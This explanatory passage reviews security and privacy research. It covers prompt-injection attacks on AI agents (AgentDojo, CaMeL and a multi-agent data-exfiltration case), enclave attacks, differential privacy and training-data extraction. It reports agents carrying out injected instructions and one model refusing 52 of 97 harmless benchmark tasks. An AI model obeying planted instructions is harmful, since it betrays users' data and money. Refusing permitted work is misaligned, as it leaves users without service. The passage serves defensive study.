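*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test environment for this threat, with simulated e-mail, Slack, travel and banking services. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file. Combining these with attackers' goals, such as sending as much money as possible to a stranger, gives 629 security cases. Ordinary code, not a language model, then checks whether the bill was paid and whether the stranger got money. Researchers can also easily add new attacks.

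Their main attack was a message telling the agent to do something else before the user's task. It succeeded against GPT-4o in up to 47.7% of cases, and in 92% of the Slack cases, where attackers controlled much of what the agent read. Addressing the user by the wrong name halved the success rate. More capable models were generally easier to attack, possibly because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions.

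One simple defence made the model choose its tools before it read any outside data. An agent that has selected only the tool for reading e-mail can't send e-mail. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. It doesn't help when the task requires the tools needed for the attack, as in 17% of the cases, or when the necessary tools can't be determined in advance.

Researchers still use AgentDojo widely. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks (2026)* uses it to compare 13 models from six providers, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments (2026)* describes a version with more than 900 combinations of tasks and attacks. But *Indirect Prompt Injections (2025)* points out that some of AgentDojo's injections overwrite information the agent needs. For example, even a perfectly secure agent can't pay a bill if the attack has replaced the bill's contents.

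The benchmark is also becoming dated. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted it for teams of agents and found that none of its attacks worked on GPT-5.5, even without an added defence, though they warned that stronger attacks might. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the environment with attacks. *StepGuard* (2026) tests its defence on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks and some legitimate third-party instructions.

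### Separating the plan from the data

Debenedetti and Tramèr then worked with Google DeepMind on CaMeL, a defence that doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) illustrates it with a request to find Bob's address in the latest e-mail and send him a reminder.

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: fetch the e-mail, extract the address, send the reminder.
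2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the e-mail and returns an address.
3. The interpreter that runs the program records that the address came from an untrusted e-mail.
4. Before sending, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address isn't one the user trusts, it can ask for approval.

The first two steps follow an earlier proposal by Willison. They stop an injected instruction from adding a step to the program, but the e-mail could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. CaMeL adds the tracking and the policies to deal with this, but it doesn't guarantee that the data is true. If a hotel's listing makes the quarantined model always recommend that hotel, the program may run as planned and still give bad advice.

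The protection makes agents less useful. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues on professional tasks for teams of agents, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. These tests used no security policies, which reduce usefulness further. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching the policies on halves CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Someone also has to write the policies. Willison worries that users who are constantly asked for approval will start agreeing to everything.

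CaMeL's tracking can also miss secret information. Garby and colleagues describe a program that sets a variable "rich" to true, changes it to false if the user's bank balance is low, and sends an e-mail if it is still true. When the balance is high, the line that changes the variable never runs, so CaMeL doesn't mark the variable as secret, and the e-mail reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with a machine-checked proof that its tracking is sound. It was about as useful on the banking tasks as CaMeL without policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

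*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents (2026)* tests attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. They succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence. With CaMeL's normal policies, they still succeeded 23.1% of the time, partly because the software failed to track where some values came from. A stricter mode stopped them all, but complete policies are much harder to write for real systems than for a test.

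CaMeL's guarantee also covers only a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues had three CaMeL agents summarise job applications from a database and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An instruction hidden in the database passed harmlessly through the first two agents as data. The second then included it in its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and e-mailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The team's solution is to pass untrusted values between agents through a separate channel that the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. On their version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channel.

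## Keeping data private when a model is run or trained

In this part of Tramèr's work, the attackers want to learn people's data. If a hospital sends scans to a cloud service, whoever runs the service might look at them. If the hospital's records were used to train a model, anyone who can query the model might recover some of them. Tramèr and Boneh addressed the first problem mainly with special hardware, and the second by adding noise during training.

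### Slalom: borrowing an untrusted processor

An *enclave* is a part of a processor that runs code in isolation from the rest of the machine and can prove which code it runs. The proof, called an attestation, is a digital signature that a remote customer can check. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that enclaves separate the cloud company that runs the chip from the manufacturer that secures it and the customer who controls the data. The customer can send encrypted data to the enclave and get an answer without the cloud company seeing either.

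In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) tried to run neural networks in enclaves, but enclaves were slow. Intel's version, SGX, had 128 MB of protected memory. VGG16, a standard image classifier, needs about 550 MB, so the processor had to keep moving data in and out. An ordinary graphics processor (GPU) was at least 50 times faster but offered no protection.

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication. The non-linear steps in between, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, take only about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16. Slalom therefore keeps those steps in the enclave and gives the multiplications to a GPU in the same machine. The cloud company controls the GPU, so it could read the data or return false results. Slalom handles each layer as follows:

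1. The enclave adds a secret random number to every input value and sends the disguised values to the GPU.
2. The GPU multiplies them by the layer's weights and returns the result.
3. The enclave subtracts a correction that it computed in advance, which leaves the true result.
4. The enclave checks this result with a quick random test.
5. It applies the non-linear step and moves on to the next layer.

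The correction works because matrix multiplication is linear. If f is the layer's multiplication, x the input and r the random numbers, then

f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r)

so the enclave can subtract f(r) to get f(x). All the arithmetic is modulo a prime, meaning that only remainders count. Suppose the prime is 101, the layer multiplies by 3, the input is 5 and r is 94. The GPU sees 99 and returns 3 × 99 = 297, which has remainder 95. The enclave has already worked out that 3 × 94 = 282 has remainder 80, and 95 − 80 gives the right answer, 15. Since r could equally have been any number from 0 to 100, the 99 reveals nothing about the 5. The enclave uses each r only once.

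The check in step 4 is Freivalds' test, from 1977. To test whether C is the product of two matrices A and B, pick a random vector s and compare Cs with A(Bs). Take these matrices:

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| Correct product | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |
| False product | 19, 22 | 43, 51 |

With s = (1, 2), Bs is (17, 23) and A(Bs) is (63, 143). Multiplying the correct product by s also gives (63, 143), but the false one gives (63, 145), so the enclave catches the error. It would have missed the error only if the second entry of s had been 0. In general, if each entry of s comes from a set of k equally likely values, the test misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/k. Slalom chose each entry from about a million values and ran the test twice per layer. For a 50-layer network, the chance that the GPU could get a wrong result past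 the enclave was less than 1 in 22 billion.

The test multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes 3n² multiplications of numbers, while the standard way of computing the product takes n³. For n = 1,000, that is 3 million compared with 1 billion. The weights of a trained model are fixed, so the enclave can do part of the test in advance and store the result in place of the weights. This cut the memory needed for VGG16 to 36 MB, well within SGX's limit.

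With checking alone, Tramèr and Boneh reported 6 to 20 times the throughput of running everything in the enclave. Adding privacy reduced this to 4 to 11 times. VGG16 had the largest gains, at 20.3 times with checking alone and 10.7 times with privacy as well. The standard version of MobileNet, a network designed to do little computation per layer, reached only 3.6 times with checking, below the reported range. The private results for the ResNet family came from a preliminary implementation that did not yet construct the corrections properly.

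The private version's gains also depend on the enclave having idle time to compute the corrections beforehand, so it suits a service whose data arrives irregularly. The model's weights are exposed to the GPU, which is fine if the model is public or belongs to the cloud company, but not if the customer wants to keep it secret. Slalom doesn't work for training, because the weights change after every batch and the corrections go out of date. The enclave also has to be secure. Researchers had already published attacks on SGX in 2018, but Tramèr and Boneh thought Intel would probably make it secure enough eventually.

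### Faster enclaves, and cheaper attacks on them

Speed is now much less of a problem. Recent Nvidia GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the protection to the GPU, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) examines its design and possible weak points. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, found that this mode slowed well-configured language models by only about 1–3%. Standard software without the right settings lost 30–40% of its speed, and training on eight GPUs lost 10–13%. They did not test security. On machines like these, there is little reason to hand work to an unprotected GPU as Slalom does.

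The security of enclaves looks worse. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, summarise TEE.fail, an attack announced in October 2025. They defeated Intel's and AMD's current server enclaves using physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. They extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them forge proofs that code was running in an enclave. They could also pass Nvidia's attestation while running programs with no protection.

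In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD takes the same view in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no fix. This limit is reasonable for remote attackers, but Slalom was meant to protect customers from the cloud company, which has physical access to its machines. Some services now verify that an enclave is in a trusted data centre, so customers again have to trust the data centre's operator.

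Physical security doesn't stop every attack, either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root secret that attestation relies on from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with the company's current type of enclave.

### Limiting what one record can change

Even a perfect enclave protects data only during the computation. The finished model may still reveal what it learned. Differential privacy limits how much the model can depend on any one person's data. A training procedure A satisfies it if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

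Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If an outcome has a 10% chance without your record, adding your record can raise that to at most about 27% when ε = 1. Your record can multiply the chance by at most e^ε, which is about 20 at ε = 3 and almost 3,000 at ε = 8, so the guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows.

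The usual method is DP-SGD, a version of the ordinary training algorithm with two changes. Each example in a batch produces a gradient gᵢ, which says how to adjust the model to do better on that example. DP-SGD first shrinks, or "clips", any gradient longer than a limit C, and then adds random noise:

g = (1/B) · [ Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ]

Here B is the batch size, and the noise has standard deviation σC in every coordinate. With C = 0.1 and B = 1,000, no single example can move the average by more than 0.0001, and the noise hides changes of about that size. Every step uses some of the privacy budget, so the developer has to choose between taking fewer steps and adding more noise.

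This greatly reduces accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, found that an older method worked better than deep learning for private training. They used a ScatterNet, a fixed set of mathematical filters that pick out patterns such as edges at different angles. Because the filters aren't trained, they can't leak anything about the training data, and only the classifier on top has to learn from private images. The table gives the paper's best accuracy at ε = 3, with the non-private linear model for comparison.

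| Data set | Deep network on raw pixels | Linear model on fixed features | Deep network on fixed features | Linear model on fixed features, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.2% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 86.2% | 89.8% | 89.1% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 59.2% | 67.0% | 69.5% | 71.1% |

The previous best private result on CIFAR-10 for a deep network was 66.2% at ε = 7.53. The linear model matched it at ε = 2.6, which makes the factor in the guarantee about 130 times smaller. Like earlier researchers, Tramèr and Boneh did not count the privacy lost by trying many settings on the same data, so the true guarantees are somewhat weaker than stated. The comparison probably still holds, since on CIFAR-10 even the linear model's worst settings did slightly better than the deep network's best.

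The linear model's advantage is better explained by how quickly it learns than by its size. It had more parameters to add noise to than the deep network on MNIST, 40,000 against 26,000, and shrinking the deep network on CIFAR-10 made little difference. Noise forces the developer to use small steps, so that the errors average out. With good features, the linear model learns quickly even in small steps, while a deep network on raw pixels uses up its privacy budget before it has learned enough. Without the privacy requirement, the deep network can take as many steps as it needs, and it outperforms the linear model.

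The "much more data" in the title is about ten times more. Tramèr and Boneh added as many as 500,000 images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 before deep networks outperformed the fixed features. A phone company might be able to collect that much extra data, but a hospital studying a rare disease could not. The easier alternative was to learn features from public images. With features learned from unlabelled ImageNet photographs, a linear model reached 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, close to the 95% it reached without privacy.

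### Starting from public data

Language models were a natural next case because developers already pretrain them on public text before adapting them to a particular task. In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021), Li, Tramèr and colleagues adapted such models with differential privacy at ε = 3 and ε = 8. They found that larger pretrained models did better, although many researchers had expected the approach to fail because the total noise grows with the number of parameters. The result fits the earlier finding that size isn't the main obstacle.

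Much of the improvement came from choosing suitable settings. Developers usually adapt language models with small batches and small steps, but private training worked best with large batches and large steps. The noise is divided by the batch size, so it obscures less of the signal when the batch is large. Making the new task resemble the model's original training task also helped. To classify a film review, for example, the model filled in the blank in "It is ___" with "awesome" or "terrible", which raised accuracy by 3–5%. Some of the private models did better than strong models trained without privacy.

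The same approach greatly improved accuracy on images. On ImageNet, the best private model trained without public data reached about 39% at ε = 8. A model pretrained on 4 billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1, about the same as the best model trained on ImageNet alone without privacy. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini cite these figures in *Position* (2022, later revised) and question whether such results deserve to be called private.

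Their main objection is that people often don't regard data about themselves on the web as public. They imagine a company that adapts GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to its users' messages with a very strong privacy guarantee. A user called Peter W. starts typing a sentence about his phone number, and the model fills in the correct number. The company can truthfully reply that the guarantee covers only the messages, and that GPT-2 learned the number from a document Peter once sent to the government. The company is imaginary, but Peter is a real person whose number GPT-2 can reproduce. Although the document had already exposed the number online, Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model spreads the information much further, and that calling the model "private" could make people distrust differential privacy where it does protect them, as in a census.

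They also think the usual tests exaggerate the benefit. ImageNet contains all ten classes of CIFAR-10, so a model pretrained on ImageNet has already learned what a cat looks like. They include Tramèr's own 92.7% result among the examples of this problem. OpenAI's CLIP model gets 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without using any of its training images, which counts as perfect privacy but is little evidence of how well the approach would work on hospital data.

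In 2023, Berrada and colleagues tested publicly pretrained models on chest X-rays and other specialised images. Accuracy came close to the best non-private results. Tramèr and colleagues accept this as evidence that public data can help with sensitive tasks, but note that nobody trained the same models without public data, so it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy came from pretraining. Better results on X-rays would not resolve the objection about Peter's phone number. To address it, they suggest pretraining on carefully selected data, or on data whose owners have agreed to its use.

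Tramèr and colleagues' third objection is that the largest models don't fit on a phone or laptop, so users have to send their own data to a cloud company to benefit from a model that protects somebody else's. They doubted that enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters, or were secure enough to protect this data. Asad and Grunseid have since run a model with 229 billion parameters on protected GPUs, losing about 1.5% in speed, but TEE.fail suggests that the doubt about security was justified.

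*Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025) calls better features essential to private training, citing Tramèr and Boneh's work among other evidence, and notes that little theory yet explains how they help.

### How much models leak

While Tramèr was still at Stanford, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that large language models memorise training examples, which can be recovered by querying the model. This is called *training-data extraction*. A common view had been that these models memorised very little, because they did almost as well on new text as on their training text. Most developers of large language models in 2020 did not use differential privacy.

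They had GPT-2 generate 600,000 pieces of text and looked for ones to which it assigned a suspiciously high probability. Probability alone is a poor guide because GPT-2 also assigns a high probability to repetitive text such as "I love you. I love you." One of their solutions was to check how much an ordinary file-compression program could shrink the same text. It can shrink repetitive text a lot but not a long random code, so if GPT-2 assigns such a code a high probability, the code was probably in its training data.

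The team selected 1,800 candidates, searched for them on the web, and asked OpenAI to check them against the training data. These checks confirmed that GPT-2 had memorised 604 of them. Of these, 46 contained the names of individuals outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. One random string of 87 characters appeared ten times in one training document and in no others. Larger versions of GPT-2 memorised more than smaller ones. The 604 examples came from a small sample, so they give little indication of how much GPT-2 memorised in total. The immediate harm was small because the training data came from the public web.

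Three years later, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) recovered more than 10,000 training examples from ChatGPT for about $200. Under earlier attacks, ChatGPT had looked about 50 times more private than any previous model. The new attack was specific to the version of ChatGPT they tested. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

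In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr at ETH studied defences that promise better accuracy than differential privacy but have no mathematical guarantee. Researchers usually test these defences with membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a particular record was in the training set. They then report how many records the attacker identifies overall.

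To illustrate the problem, Aerni and colleagues describe an absurd defence that protects everyone except one person, whose membership in the data it announces publicly. With 50,000 people, the average leakage is close to zero even though the named person has no privacy, and adding more people makes the defence look even better.

The risk can be nearly as uneven in real models. The team used 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure the risk to each image separately. When the attack wrongly identified only 0.1% of non-members as members, it correctly identified 4% of members on average, but it identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images were odd or mislabelled, such as a boat on land or people labelled "truck". If the same is true of medical records, patients with the most unusual conditions would be at greatest risk.

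Training thousands of models for every test is impractical, so Aerni and colleagues propose planting a few hundred unusual examples in the data and measuring the leakage on those. On CIFAR-10, 500 mislabelled images and 64 models produced nearly the same estimate as the 20,000 models. They tested five defences this way, using adaptive attacks, and found about ten times more leakage than the usual evaluations did. One defence, HAMP, replaces the model's confidence scores with random ones in the same order. Earlier research had shown that attackers can get around such masking by using only the model's predicted labels, much as in model stealing.

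None of the five defenses did as well as DP-SGD tuned for high accuracy. To reach that accuracy, the team had to add so little noise that the formal guarantee became meaningless. Above about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, ε can exceed 100 million. Clipping and a little noise therefore seem to protect people better in practice than anyone can currently prove, although a stronger attack might show otherwise.
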